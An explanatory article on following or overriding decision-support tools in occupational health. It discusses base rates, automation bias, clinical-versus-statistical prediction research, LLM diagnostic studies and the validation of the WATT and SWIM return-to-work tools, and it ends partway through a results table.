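# Following or Overriding a Decision-Support Tool: Professional Judgement and Algorithmic Advice in Occupational Health and Clinical Practice

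## What does a decision-support tool contribute to an occupational health decision?

Occupational health is the branch of health care that deals with the effects of work on health and of health on the ability to work. Its doctors and nurses spend much of their time judging whether a person can do a particular job, which hospital doctors seldom have to do in writing. Decision-support tools now offer them help with this. Such a tool is software that gives a professional a prediction, an alert or a recommendation about a particular person and leaves the decision to the professional. The definition includes pop-ups in health records and chatbots that give advice, but not systems that decide by themselves or programs that only store test results.

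### The decisions and the people who make them

The central judgement is fitness for work, meaning whether a person can do a particular job without unacceptable risk to themselves or others, with or without adjustments. The answer depends on the job as well as the person, so two people with the same diagnosis can get opposite answers. Epilepsy may rule out driving a train but make little difference to keeping accounts.

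Occupational health also involves several related decisions. After a long absence, someone has to advise when the worker can return, to which duties and for how many hours. If the worker claims a disability benefit, someone has to assess how much work they can still do. In many countries, an insurance physician makes this assessment for a benefit or insurance body. Practitioners also triage incoming cases, deciding which ones a nurse can handle and which need a doctor or a referral to a specialist.

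Health surveillance works differently because it usually starts with people who feel well. A service repeatedly checks workers who face a known hazard, such as noise or wood dust, to catch disease early. In 2026 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, issued its first prohibition notice against an occupational health provider. Inspectors had found untrained and unsupervised staff carrying out surveillance, so early asthma, dermatitis and hearing loss could go unnoticed. HSE objected partly because this gave employers false assurance that someone was watching for disease. A poor decision-support tool could give employers the same false assurance.

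Doctors do only part of this work. The UK government's *Understanding Occupational Health Provision 2023-24* describes multidisciplinary teams in which other clinical and non-clinical staff work alongside a nurse and a doctor. Doctors are also scarce. *Occupational medicine in the EU*, a discussion paper from the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA), reports a survey of national associations of occupational physicians in 22 countries. Of these associations, 19 perceived a shortage of specialists. The UK entry lists 977 doctors in occupational practice for some 34 million employed people, or about 35,000 workers per doctor. A study cited in the paper considered one doctor per 5,000 workers reasonable for richer countries. Software that sorts cases or drafts reports is obviously appealing in such a service, whether or not it is accurate.

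EU-OSHA describes the practitioner as having a special responsibility to both the worker and the employer. The employer pays for all or most of the service in most of the 22 countries. In 16 of the 22, the associations ranked the employer's human resources department as the specialist's most frequent contact. The worker may be hoping for lighter duties or may be afraid of losing the job.

In the UK, occupational health practitioners advise the employer, who then decides. Andrew Western, replying for the Department for Work and Pensions in UK Parliament's *Occupational Health* (2026), said that occupational health offers employers advice on fitness for work, workplace adjustments, rehabilitation and return to work. Freeths' *Occupational Health* (2026), a law firm's guide for accountancy practices, warns managers against the "surprisingly common" misconception that the report is the final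 word, since the employer remains responsible for judging which adjustments are reasonable and whether a dismissal is justified.

A practitioner turns a decision-support tool's output into an opinion for a manager, who may never learn that a tool was involved. If the manager treats that opinion as settled, nobody after the practitioner is likely to catch any mistake the tool made.

### Four kinds of tool

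A rule-based alert is the easiest kind of decision support to understand. Someone writes a condition in advance and the software checks every record against it. For example, a service that tests press operators' hearing each year could use a rule that compares each new test with the worker's first one and raises an alert if hearing at a chosen pitch has worsened by 15 decibels (an invented figure). The nurse sees a coloured banner on the record, perhaps with a suggestion to repeat the test. *Use of advanced technologies by occupational physicians in Brazil* (Ogata, Malik and Felix, 2026) describes similar support inside electronic health records, where software identifies abnormal results and suggests treatment guidelines. The nurse can check the alert by reading two numbers, and can easily see what the rule leaves out, such as whether the worker had a heavy cold on the day of the test.

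With a regression score, statisticians take the records of past workers, note who had the outcome of interest, and calculate a weight for each piece of information. The tool adds up the weighted items for a new worker and converts the total into a probability. Here is an invented score for the risk of long-term sickness absence in the coming year:

z = −3.0 + 0.04 × (sick days last year) + 0.9 (if the worker rates their health as poor) + 0.6 (if the job is heavy manual work)

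probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A desk worker with 20 sick days and poor self-rated health has z = −1.3, which gives a probability of 21%. If the same person did heavy manual work, z would be −0.7 and the probability 33%. The practitioner may see the percentage, or only a label such as "raised risk", which requires someone to choose a cut-off. With a cut-off of 25%, the desk worker gets no label, though 21% may be well above the average for the firm.

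Predicting sick leave can also affect how much leave people take. In interviews summarised by the American College of Occupational and Environmental Medicine (ACOEM), people worried that a prediction might become self-fulfilling and even increase absence. Several employees thought instead that it might motivate them to improve their health.

A machine-learning classifier also learns from past cases, but its developers do not fix a short formula beforehand. They supply examples with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal values, often a very large number of them, until its outputs match those answers well. For example, a tool for pneumoconiosis, a group of lung diseases caused by inhaled dust, converts a quarry worker's chest X-ray into a number between 0 and 1. The physician typically sees a label such as "suspected", sometimes with the suspicious area of the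 image highlighted, but cannot redo the sum as they could with the regression score. In their narrative review *How can artificial intelligence be used within occupational medicine to identify early*, Diaconescu, Gurzu and colleagues (2025) consider this opacity a particular problem where the output informs a fitness-for-work judgement.

Most of these classifiers are still research projects. A review summarised by ACOEM covered 27 studies published between 2014 and 2024, which used 47 algorithms in total. Seventeen studies dealt with occupational health risks, such as hearing loss in steel workers or blood changes after exposure to benzene, and only five with return to work and the duration of disability. Diaconescu and colleagues found that few tools had been tested in routine workplace conditions and that performance varied substantially between studies.

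A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that answers questions and drafts recommendations in ordinary language. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot are familiar examples. In Personnel Today's *AI in occupational health* (2025), a working group of iOH, the UK's Association of Occupational Health and Wellbeing Professionals, reported that practitioners used such tools to draft and clarify reports, write clinical notes, summarise medical conditions and research rehabilitation plans. For example, a nurse might enter the notes on a warehouse worker with back pain and ask for a report to the manager. The finished paragraph might propose four weeks of reduced hours and no heavy lifting, usually with no probability attached and nothing to show which details came from the notes and which the model added. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Guidance for UK Occupational Health* (Healey,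 O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) therefore tells practitioners to check AI responses against the source documents.

Proposing the four weeks is decision support, even if the nurse only asked for a draft, whereas shortening an email is just typing help. The checklist from Healey and colleagues makes much the same distinction. Software that generates referrals or management plans, or that interprets health data beyond simple transcription, probably counts as a medical device in the UK.

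### What a flag means

Each of these tools can miss true cases or flag non-cases, and standard measures describe how often. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of a group with the condition or outcome, before taking any test or score into account.

In this example, which uses invented counts, a questionnaire-based tool screens 1,000 woodworkers for occupational asthma. Fifty of them have the disease, a base rate of 5%.

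| | Has asthma | Does not have asthma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the worker | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Tool does not flag the worker | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is 855 out of 950, or 90%. Those look like respectable figures, and yet of the 135 workers with a flag only 40 have asthma, about 30%. A practitioner who reads "90% specificity" as "90% of flags are right" has made a large mistake. The share of flags that are right depends on the base rate as well:

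share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Suppose the same tool were used in a clinic that sees only workers with breathing trouble, where 20% have occupational asthma. If its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same (they may not, since the clinic's patients differ from the workforce in other ways too), it would flag 160 true cases and 80 others per 1,000 people, so two in three flags would be correct. The absence of a flag would be less reassuring, because about 5% of unflagged people in the clinic would have the disease, compared with about 1% in the workforce. A practitioner therefore needs to know which group a worker belongs to before deciding how much a flag should count.

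### Following and overriding

Overriding a tool means deciding against its recommendation after seeing it. For example, a physician overrides the flag if they examine one of the 135 flagged woodworkers, find normal lung function and no link between symptoms and shifts, and advise that the worker can stay in the job. Given the table, this should happen often, so a high override rate is not by itself a sign of a problem.

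Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead to a commission error, which means acting on a tool's wrong advice, as when the physician accepts the flag and recommends moving a healthy joiner away from the workshop. It can also lead to an omission error, which means missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, one of the ten unflagged workers with asthma may mention that the wheeze clears up every holiday, and a nurse may not follow this up because the tool raised no flag. Omission errors are harder to discover afterwards because the record contains nothing to prompt a second look.

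Under-reliance means giving a tool's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. A physician who dismisses every flag from this tool because most are false is under-relying on it. A flagged woodworker is about six times as likely to have asthma as the average colleague, which should be enough to justify at least a breathing test.

The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Practitioners can do this only as far as the available information allows, because nobody knows at the time which flags are right, and a well-reasoned decision can still turn out badly. A low override rate does not establish appropriate reliance, since a practitioner who accepted all advice without checking it would have the lowest rate. Even a perfectly accurate prediction would not settle fitness for work, which also depends on what risk is acceptable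 and how the job can be adapted.

### How far practitioners use these tools now

The available surveys are weak but point in a similar direction. *Why AI governance in occupational health cannot wait* (Black, 2026), a guest post for the UK's Society of Occupational Medicine, reports that 60% of the UK occupational health professionals surveyed had experimented with AI tools, mainly for documentation, research and administration. Only 12% used AI in clinical decision-making, and 80% agreed that AI cannot replace expert judgement in complex case management. The last figure reflects professional opinion and is not evidence of whether experts or AI judge such cases better.

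Black gives no survey date, sample size or response rate, so readers cannot tell how well the percentages represent the profession. The earlier iOH survey in Personnel Today drew 86 responses in 35 days, and more than half of the respondents used AI somewhere in their practice. Black belongs to the group that ran that survey and planned to repeat it, so the 60% figure may come from a later round. Because Black does not confirm this, the two results are better treated as separate.

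The 12% figure could also be well below the true share of practitioners whose advice to employers draws in some way on a tool's output. A practitioner who asks an LLM for ideas about a rehabilitation plan, then edits the answer into a report, might tick "documentation", "research" or "clinical decision-making".

Ogata and colleagues, who describe their method more fully, invited about 1,600 Brazilian occupational physicians in May and June 2025, and 260 (16.3%) completed the questionnaire. Just over half (52.1%) used AI tools at work daily or weekly. Among those who used technological resources in daily practice, 88% had electronic records and only 20% had clinical decision support focused on workers' health. Ogata and colleagues infer that most of the AI use was administrative, which would match the British pattern. Their 4.69% margin of error assumes a random sample, but the respondents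 volunteered to answer an online questionnaire about technology, so enthusiasts may well be over-represented.

Only 35.7% of the Brazilian respondents had taken any course or training in digital technologies in the previous two years, although 91.1% said they were willing to train in AI and digital tools. The gap between the 35.7% and the 52.1% who use AI every week suggests that a fair number of these physicians use it without recent training, though the published figures do not show how far the two groups overlap.

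Surveys from outside occupational health give some idea of how many clinicians use AI. In the Royal College of Physicians' *Snapshot of UK physicians artificial intelligence in healthcare*, 16% of 571 respondents used AI in clinical practice every day, 15% used it weekly and 30% never used it. Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports on a larger survey by the publisher Elsevier of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries, conducted between December 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 49% used AI for work and 37% considered AI tools trustworthy (21% in the UK). Among those who used AI for work, 56% frequently or always used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Copilot, while 34% frequently or always used tools made for clinical work, up from 22% a year earlier.

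## When does a formula predict better than an experienced clinician?

Most practitioners in Black's survey thought AI could not replace expert judgement in complex cases. Psychologists have tested such claims since the 1920s, mostly with tools far simpler than AI. They compare a clinician's predictions with a formula's on the same set of cases and count how often each is right. The formula is usually at least as accurate as the clinician. However, its average advantage is modest, and the reasons for it apply to some occupational health decisions much more than to others.

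### Seventy years of comparisons

The American psychologist Paul Meehl started the modern dispute with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which contrasted two ways of combining facts about a person. In clinical prediction, someone thinks the facts over and forms an impression. In statistical prediction, an equation, a table or a simple count turns the facts into a forecast, and anyone who applies it gets the same answer. The dispute is only about how to combine the facts, so an equation can include a nurse's impression that a patient seems withdrawn.

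Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods. According to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the statistical method did at least as well in every one. (Meehl had originally scored one study for the clinicians, but a later critic found that its statistics were inflated.)

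In 1941, Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were plain facts, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, and others were psychiatrists' impressions. The psychiatric staff made their predictions at a case conference. According to figures reproduced by Grove and Meehl, the scale was correct for about 81% of the 343 patients and the psychiatrists for about 45%. The psychiatrists' figure is probably too high, because a staff meeting also judged how the patients had done.

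The difference in accuracy between a formula and an expert is usually smaller than that. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that used only an aptitude score and school grades. The counsellors had both of these, plus questionnaires, further tests and an interview with each student. Despite this extra information, they predicted women's first-year grades only about as well as the equation did, and men's somewhat worse.

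By 1989 nearly 100 studies had compared formulas with clinicians, and Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported much the same result in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*. They insisted that researchers test a formula on new cases, because it will look good on the data used to build it.

The best-known review, published by Grove and four colleagues in 2000, covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour, with 617 separate comparisons. The clinicians always had at least the information used in the formula, and in most studies they had more. Grove's team counted one method as better only if the gap was roughly as large as 60% correct against 50%. In Grove and Meehl's early summary, the formula was better in 64 studies, the clinicians were better in 8, and 64 were draws. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives the figures for the published version as 63 (46%), 8 (6%)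 and 65 (48%). On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Clinicians with more experience or longer training did no better against them.

So nearly half the studies were draws. Grove and Meehl argue that a draw should count for the formula because using it costs less. Meehl estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as a clerk with a formula. That argument is weaker in occupational health, where a practitioner has to see the worker anyway to discuss the job and possible adjustments. Aegisdottir and colleagues (2006) later reviewed 67 studies of mental health predictions and found that statistical methods improved accuracy by 13% in the most rigorous studies. The gain varied with the kind of prediction, the setting and the amount of information available, so a practitioner cannot assume that it applies equally to every score.

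### Why the formula tends to win

Suppose two desk workers have the same number of sick days and rate their health equally poorly. A nurse sees one first thing in the morning and records "low risk", and sees the other at the end of a bad afternoon and records "raised risk", though nothing about the workers explains the difference. The invented sickness-absence score in the previous section would give both of them 21%.

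Goldberg showed in 1970 how much this kind of inconsistency reduces accuracy. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using a pool of 861 patients with known diagnoses. For each clinician, he fitted a regression that estimated how much weight that person gave to each of the test's 11 scales. He then applied the 29 formulas to new cases, which the clinicians also judged. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Each formula contained only the clinician's own habits, so the gain must come from applying those habits the same way every time.

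Researchers express this with the lens model equation, which in simplified form is:

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Accuracy here means the correlation between a person's judgements and the outcomes. Rₑ measures how well the best formula could predict the outcome from the available facts. G measures how closely the person's typical weighting of those facts agrees with the best weighting, and Rₛ measures how consistently the person applies their own weighting. With invented values of 0.6 for Rₑ, 0.9 for G and 0.75 for Rₛ, the clinician's accuracy is 0.41. A formula that copies the clinician's typical weighting has an Rₛ of 1, which raises accuracy to 0.54. Switching to the best weights adds another 0.06. In this example, inconsistency lowers accuracy more than twice as much as poor weighting does. A large meta-analysis of such studies by Karelaia and Hogarth also traced much of the formulas' advantage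 to consistency.

This helps to explain why a formula can beat clinical intuition even if nobody has calculated its weights from data, as Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Giving every fact the same weight works well. The user puts the facts on a common scale, adds those that raise the risk and subtracts those that lower it.

The reason is partly arithmetical. If two facts have ideal weights of 2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.3 with each other, a score that weights them equally still correlates 0.97 with the ideal score and ranks people in nearly the same order. In the lens equation above, a G of 0.97 gives an accuracy of 0.58, compared with 0.60 for the best formula.

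*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) describes a formula from Dawes that subtracts the number of arguments a couple has from the number of times they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had a positive score. In a much larger test in 1928, Burgess counted how many of 21 background factors were favourable for each of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable share of cases undecided.

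Grove and Meehl found that unweighted sums of raw scores performed less well than regression formulas. This may be partly because raw scores are not on a common scale. If a score adds sick days to a health rating from 1 to 5, the sick days will largely determine the total. An occupational health service without the data for a regression could still agree on a handful of risk factors and count them, and this might well be more accurate than its staff's overall impressions. The staff would need their experience to choose the right factors.

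### The broken leg

Meehl also gave one of the best arguments for overriding a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would keep the 90% estimate. The equation doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare that its developers may never have seen one in their data, but anyone can infer that a broken leg will probably keep him at home.

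A broken-leg case, then, is one with a rare, decisive fact that the formula does not include. If the desk worker with a 21% risk of long-term absence has a hip replacement booked for next month, the practitioner should disregard the 21%. The score has no item for planned surgery, and the worker will need weeks to recover whatever her past record.

It would be different if the practitioner raised the estimate because the employee "seems unmotivated". That impression is common and hard to verify, and it may well come from the same 20 sick days the score already includes.

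Dawes, Faust and Meehl objected that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula tend to find so many "broken leg" exceptions that their harmful corrections outnumber the helpful ones. This is easy to believe of occupational health, where nearly every worker has something unusual about their health, job or manager, and a practitioner can almost always build a plausible story around it. The objection does not count against departing from a formula for something like the hip operation, but it suggests that such departures should be fairly rare and that the practitioner should be able to name the fact behind each one.

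A related complaint is that statistics describe groups, whereas clinicians treat individuals. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a patient who is considering a risky operation and asks how many people die from it. If the surgeon answered that the percentages do not matter because the patient is unique, the patient would be right to be alarmed. Grove and Meehl concede, however, that choosing the group is a real difficulty. A 58-year-old scaffolder with diabetes could be grouped with scaffolders, people with diabetes or people close to retirement, and each group may have a different rate of long-term absence.

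### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting faulty intuition, while Klein had mostly studied experts with excellent intuition. They worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and ended up agreeing on most things. In their view, skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough for the available cues to be informative, and long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

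Some nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Researchers found that these nurses could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, though at first the nurses could not explain how. Careful interviews then identified the cues they used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. By contrast, when Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army as a young man, he felt sure that he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident. He and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

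Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein cite an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

Physicians and nurses appear both on a list of professions with real expertise and on a list of those that perform poorly, because they are good at some of their tasks and not at others. The same person may diagnose well and forecast badly. Kahneman and Klein do not discuss occupational health, but their conditions seem to divide its work in a similar way:

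| Task | How regular are the cues? | Does the practitioner learn the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising occupational asthma or dermatitis | Fairly regular: symptoms often ease away from work | Often within weeks, from further tests |
| Forecasting a return to work after back pain | Less regular: managers, money and family also matter | Only if the service follows the case |
| Declaring a worker fit for a job | Depends on the condition and the job | Mainly when something goes wrong |
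| Declaring a worker unfit for a job | Depends on the condition and the job | Almost never |

Suppose a physician declares a scaffolder with a heart condition unfit to work at height, and his employer moves him to the yard, where he stays well. The decision may have saved his life, or he might have worked safely on scaffolding until he retired. The physician cannot find out which, even after twenty more years of making such decisions.

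A mistaken "fit" is different because it may lead to an accident that everybody hears about. A physician who learns mainly from accidents is likely to become too cautious without finding out. As on the typhoid ward, the physician's judgement may even help to make itself true, because a worker who spends a year at home on the physician's advice may lose strength and confidence, and so look less fit at the next assessment. UK practitioners get even less feedback, because the employer often decides after they have closed the case.

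None of this means a formula would judge fitness better. Kahneman and Klein say that a good algorithm needs a reliable measure of the outcome and a body of similar cases. For workers whom physicians have declared unfit, the outcome that matters is also missing from the data. Developers could instead train a tool on the physicians' past decisions. Like Goldberg's formulas, it would probably be more consistent than the physicians, but it would also reproduce any excess caution they shared.

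The case for using a formula is stronger where outcomes are recorded, such as sickness absence or how long injured workers stay off work. Grove and Meehl suggest that a clinic that doubts a borrowed formula should count the correct and incorrect predictions made by the formula and by its own clinicians until it has a few hundred cases. An occupational health service could do this for absence forecasts, but not for "unfit" decisions.

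### What recent AI changes

In Meehl's comparisons, people usually gathered the facts and the formula only combined them. An LLM can read the notes, ask questions and choose tests itself, so it should be compared with the clinician on the whole task. It may also notice a rare but decisive fact, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example, if somebody wrote it down. However, an LLM can give different answers when run twice on the same case, and much of the older formulas' advantage came from their consistency. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), which compares several AI systems with one another, ran each system five times per case. The evidence for simple formulas therefore does not carry over to LLMs, which need comparisons of their own.

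Some comparisons now use real patients' records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of emergency patients at three points between triage and admission, with only the information that physicians had at the time. Overall, the model outperformed two experienced physicians. The paper, by Brodeur and colleagues in *Science*, reports that at triage the model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of 76 cases (51 patients), against 55.3% (42 patients) for the human comparison. The nine-patient gap could easily shrink or grow in another sample, but it is hard to dismiss because the records contain the least information at triage.

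Ferber and colleagues published a larger comparison in *Nature* in June 2026. It tested MIRA, an AI agent that takes histories, orders tests and prepares treatment decisions inside a simulated hospital record system, against physicians. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion piece by a hospital physician in Hindustan Times, reports diagnostic accuracy of 87.8% for MIRA and 78.1% for physicians across 311 cases, a difference of about 30 cases.

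TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), the developers' own announcement, describes the tests as retrospective simulations using real patient cases. The cases covered eight diagnoses and came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, so both comparisons use records from the same hospital. The physicians in the study worked in internal medicine, radiology and haemato-oncology, and emergency doctors might have done better on emergency cases.

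MIRA questioned its patients, but each "patient" was another AI agent. According to a press summary from Nature Asia, this agent's answers matched the histories in the clinical notes. It could therefore report only what a clinician had already thought worth asking about and writing down. Real patients forget things, play down symptoms and mention the important one as they are leaving. Google's AMIE, a conversational system described in *Nature* at the same time, had a similar limit. The Next Web reports that both systems were tested only on simulated patients, through text, and that the experts behind them do not consider them ready for real medicine.

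Written records can also reveal the diagnosis, because the team may already know it by the time someone writes up the hospital history. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* therefore excluded admissions whose history disclosed the diagnosis. It still scored every answer against the diagnosis recorded for the admission. This is the usual practice, but it treats the recorded diagnosis as correct, so a system that repeated the hospital doctors' mistake would be scored as right.

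These weaknesses concern the tests, and the systems themselves may improve. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* points out that MIRA and AMIE both ran on base models that were already outdated when the papers appeared. Newer models would probably score higher on the same records, but they would still be reading what clinicians had written, without having to examine anyone.

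Missing information matters even more when assessing fitness for work. A hospital record may describe a worker's heart disease in detail but give their job only as "warehouse". Workers also have reasons to exaggerate or play down symptoms such as breathlessness. An occupational physician can watch the worker climb a flight of stairs, or visit the site to check whether the "light duties" on offer include climbing a ladder.

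## How accurate are occupational health tools compared with the professionals?

Occupational health tools have tended to beat professionals in tests run by the tools' developers, but to do less well when researchers tried them on new cases. Some of these tests don't measure accuracy, because they score the tool against one professional's opinion, or against a treatment a professional had already chosen, rather than against what happened to the worker.

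### Alberta's triage tool

The Work Assessment Triage Tool (WATT) helps therapists choose a rehabilitation programme for injured workers in Alberta, Canada. The workers have problems such as sprains, fractures or back pain and are claiming from the Workers' Compensation Board, which insures employees against injury at work. The tool has 18 items, including how long ago the injury happened, how much pain the worker reports and whether the employer can offer lighter duties. Its recommendations range from no further rehabilitation to an intensive programme that also deals with psychological problems, with physiotherapy and workplace programmes in between.

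The developers trained the Work Assessment Triage Tool (WATT) on the records of 8,611 people who had a work assessment between December 2009 and January 2011. In 2013 they reported that it was better than clinicians at selecting programmes that led to a return to work. A later study, *Accuracy of the Örebro Musculoskeletal Pain Questionnaire and Work Assessment Triage Tool*, reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.94 for WATT and 0.86 for the clinicians. The AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

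That was an internal test, on claims from the same batch the developers had used to build the tool. External validation means testing a tool on people whose data was not used to build it. As with the older formulas, a good result on the original data may partly reflect coincidences. For example, if the few roofers in the data all happened to do well in one programme, the tool may keep recommending that programme to roofers.

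Qin (2014), in *Evaluation of A Clinical Decision Support Tool for Selecting Optimal Rehabilitation Intervention*, compared WATT with clinicians on 432 new claimants in Edmonton. The two recommended the same programme in only 19% to 46% of cases, depending on the comparison. Among the claimants who returned to work, 31 had taken a programme that their clinician had not recommended, and WATT's recommendation matched that programme for 14 of them. The research team decided it could not recommend wider use of the tool. In the thesis, Qin concludes more cautiously that the data cannot show whether WATT or the clinicians gave better advice, which seems right with so few informative cases.

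Qin suggests several reasons for the disappointing result. The new claimants differed from the earlier ones, and too few of them had failed to return to work. The developers had also adjusted their training data because some programmes were rare, and this may have distorted the recommendations. Clinicians rarely recommended workplace programmes, although research supported them. Because Qin used the clinicians' advice as the standard, WATT's score fell whenever it proposed such a programme and the clinician did not.

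Two larger analyses followed. In a sample of 5,296 workers assessed between January 2013 and December 2016, WATT had an accuracy of 73%. *Validity of the Work Assessment Triage Tool for Selecting Rehabilitation Interventions* (Gross, Steenstra and colleagues, 2020) used data on 28,919 workers from the same four years and reported an accuracy of 60% for the tool and 72% for human recommendations. Gross and colleagues concluded that WATT had become less accurate in a more recent cohort and needed revision. But both samples cover the same period, so the drop from 73% to 60% cannot itself show that the tool became less accurate over time.

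The 0.60 is also hard to interpret. WATT's sensitivity for selecting successful programmes was 0.13 and its specificity 0.87, and 23,124 of the 28,919 workers (80%) had a positive outcome within 30 days. If each worker counted once, the accuracy would be:

0.80 × 0.13 + 0.20 × 0.87 = 0.28

The published figures are consistent only if successes made up about 36% of whatever the researchers counted. They may have counted combinations of workers and programmes, but the abstract does not specify the unit, so the 0.60 cannot be taken to mean "right about 60% of workers". The human recommendations still did better, provided that the researchers scored them in the same way.

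### How the scoring favoured the clinicians

The Örebro study reanalysed data on 2,872 of the Alberta workers, all with back or neck problems. The researchers sorted the programmes into three levels of intensity and checked whether each worker had undertaken the recommended level. They counted a recommendation as correct if the worker undertook that level and returned to work, or did not undertake it and did not return. Workers counted as having returned if they were not receiving a full day of wage replacement 30 days after the assessment. Besides WATT and the clinicians, the study tested the Örebro questionnaire, which has 25 questions about psychological and work-related barriers to recovery.

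This method favours whichever advice the workers followed. About 84% of the workers returned to work, so a recommendation that matched the programme would usually count as correct whether or not the programme had helped. The clinicians' advice matched the programme in 75% of cases and WATT's in 40%, which is unsurprising because the clinicians never saw WATT's advice. The last column below, calculated from the study's figures, shows how accurate each would have been if matching the programme made no difference to the chance of returning to work.

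| Source of the recommendation | Matched the programme undertaken | Reported accuracy | Accuracy if matching made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 75% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| WATT | 40% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Örebro questionnaire (original cut-offs) | 31% | 0.40 | 0.37 |

So the clinicians' 24-point lead over WATT is what one would expect if neither had any skill at choosing programmes and workers mostly went where the clinicians sent them. The AUCs are consistent with this, at 0.50 for clinicians and 0.49 for WATT. If Gross and colleagues scored recommendations in a similar way, the same effect probably raised their figure of 0.72 for humans.

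The clinicians' score fell from 0.86 in the 2013 test to 0.50. Ageing software cannot explain that fall, which suggests that the different patients and scoring also caused much of WATT's fall from 0.94.

The Örebro questionnaire did slightly better than the no-difference figure. Matching treatment to risk level was associated with better outcomes only among low-risk workers, who received little or no treatment, and with worse outcomes among high-risk workers who entered the intensive programme. The questionnaire may have identified the people who would recover quickly anyway. The researchers thought it was too early to base treatment choices on it and called for a randomised trial, which would separate the effect of a programme from the health of the people who enter it.

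### How a tool loses its advantage

Even a tool that passes a fair test may become less accurate later. Suppose that in 2010 only the more helpful employers in a province offered injured workers lighter duties, and that their workers usually came back within a month. A tool trained on those records would treat an offer of lighter duties as a sign of a quick return. If the insurer then persuaded nearly every employer to make the offer, the offer would no longer identify the helpful ones. The tool would still give it the old weight, and so would predict too early a return for many workers.

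Statisticians call this concept drift, a change in the relationship between the facts and the outcome. A clinician who kept seeing workers fail to return to such employers might adjust within months. The tool would stay the same until somebody retrained it, so the consistency that helps formulas beat clinicians on familiar cases becomes a disadvantage.

Accuracy can also fall without any change in that relationship. A service may start to see older workers or more complicated injuries, which the tool learned little about. A rehabilitation programme may keep its name while its staff and content change. Developers can also create a mismatch when they adjust the training data to give rare programmes more influence. In the Örebro study, WATT recommended the lightest options to only 7 of the 2,872 workers, although 1,426 of them took one.

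Some tools remain accurate when tested on new people. A nine-item tool for predicting long-term absence among sick-listed retail workers had an AUC of 0.91 in a validation sample of 14,226, though data were available for only 13% of the workers in that sample. The result does not show whether the tool would predict long-term absence better than an occupational physician.

### Sick leave in Hong Kong

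The Smart Work Injury Management (SWIM) system predicts the length of an injured worker's sick leave and their percentage of permanent disability. Its users are case managers, who coordinate treatment and the return to work for employers and insurers. Many are not clinicians, but their work overlaps with that of occupational health staff, who also forecast return to work.

In *Smart Work Injury Management (SWIM) System*, Ng, Chen and colleagues (2023) report that they built SWIM from 90,154 records held by one consultancy firm and compared its predictions with those of case managers in 2,932 cases. For ordinary cases, SWIM's estimates of sick leave were wrong by 9.7 days on average, and the managers' by 16.3 days. For serious cases, the average error was 107 days for SWIM and 155 days for the managers. SWIM was also more accurate about permanent disability in serious cases, but slightly less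 accurate in ordinary ones.

Ng and colleagues' table of inputs casts some doubt on these results because it includes the total number of sick-leave days and the date the case closed, which nobody can know when a worker has just been injured. Elsewhere they list the inputs without these two items, so the system may have used them only in training. If the model received either item during the test, its inputs contained part of the answer.

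*Evaluation of the Accuracy of the Smart Work Injury Management (SWIM) System* (Yeung, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested SWIM on 442 claims from an insurance company, including 332 in which the worker had sued the employer. Some of the researchers had also helped develop SWIM, but the cases were new. Three case managers estimated the same claims from a spreadsheet, as if each injury had just been reported.

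| Mean days of sick leave | Actual | SWIM | Manager A (4 years' experience) | Manager B (9 years, a nurse) | Manager C (about 20 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 non-litigated cases | 271 | 110 | 109 | 190 | 169 |
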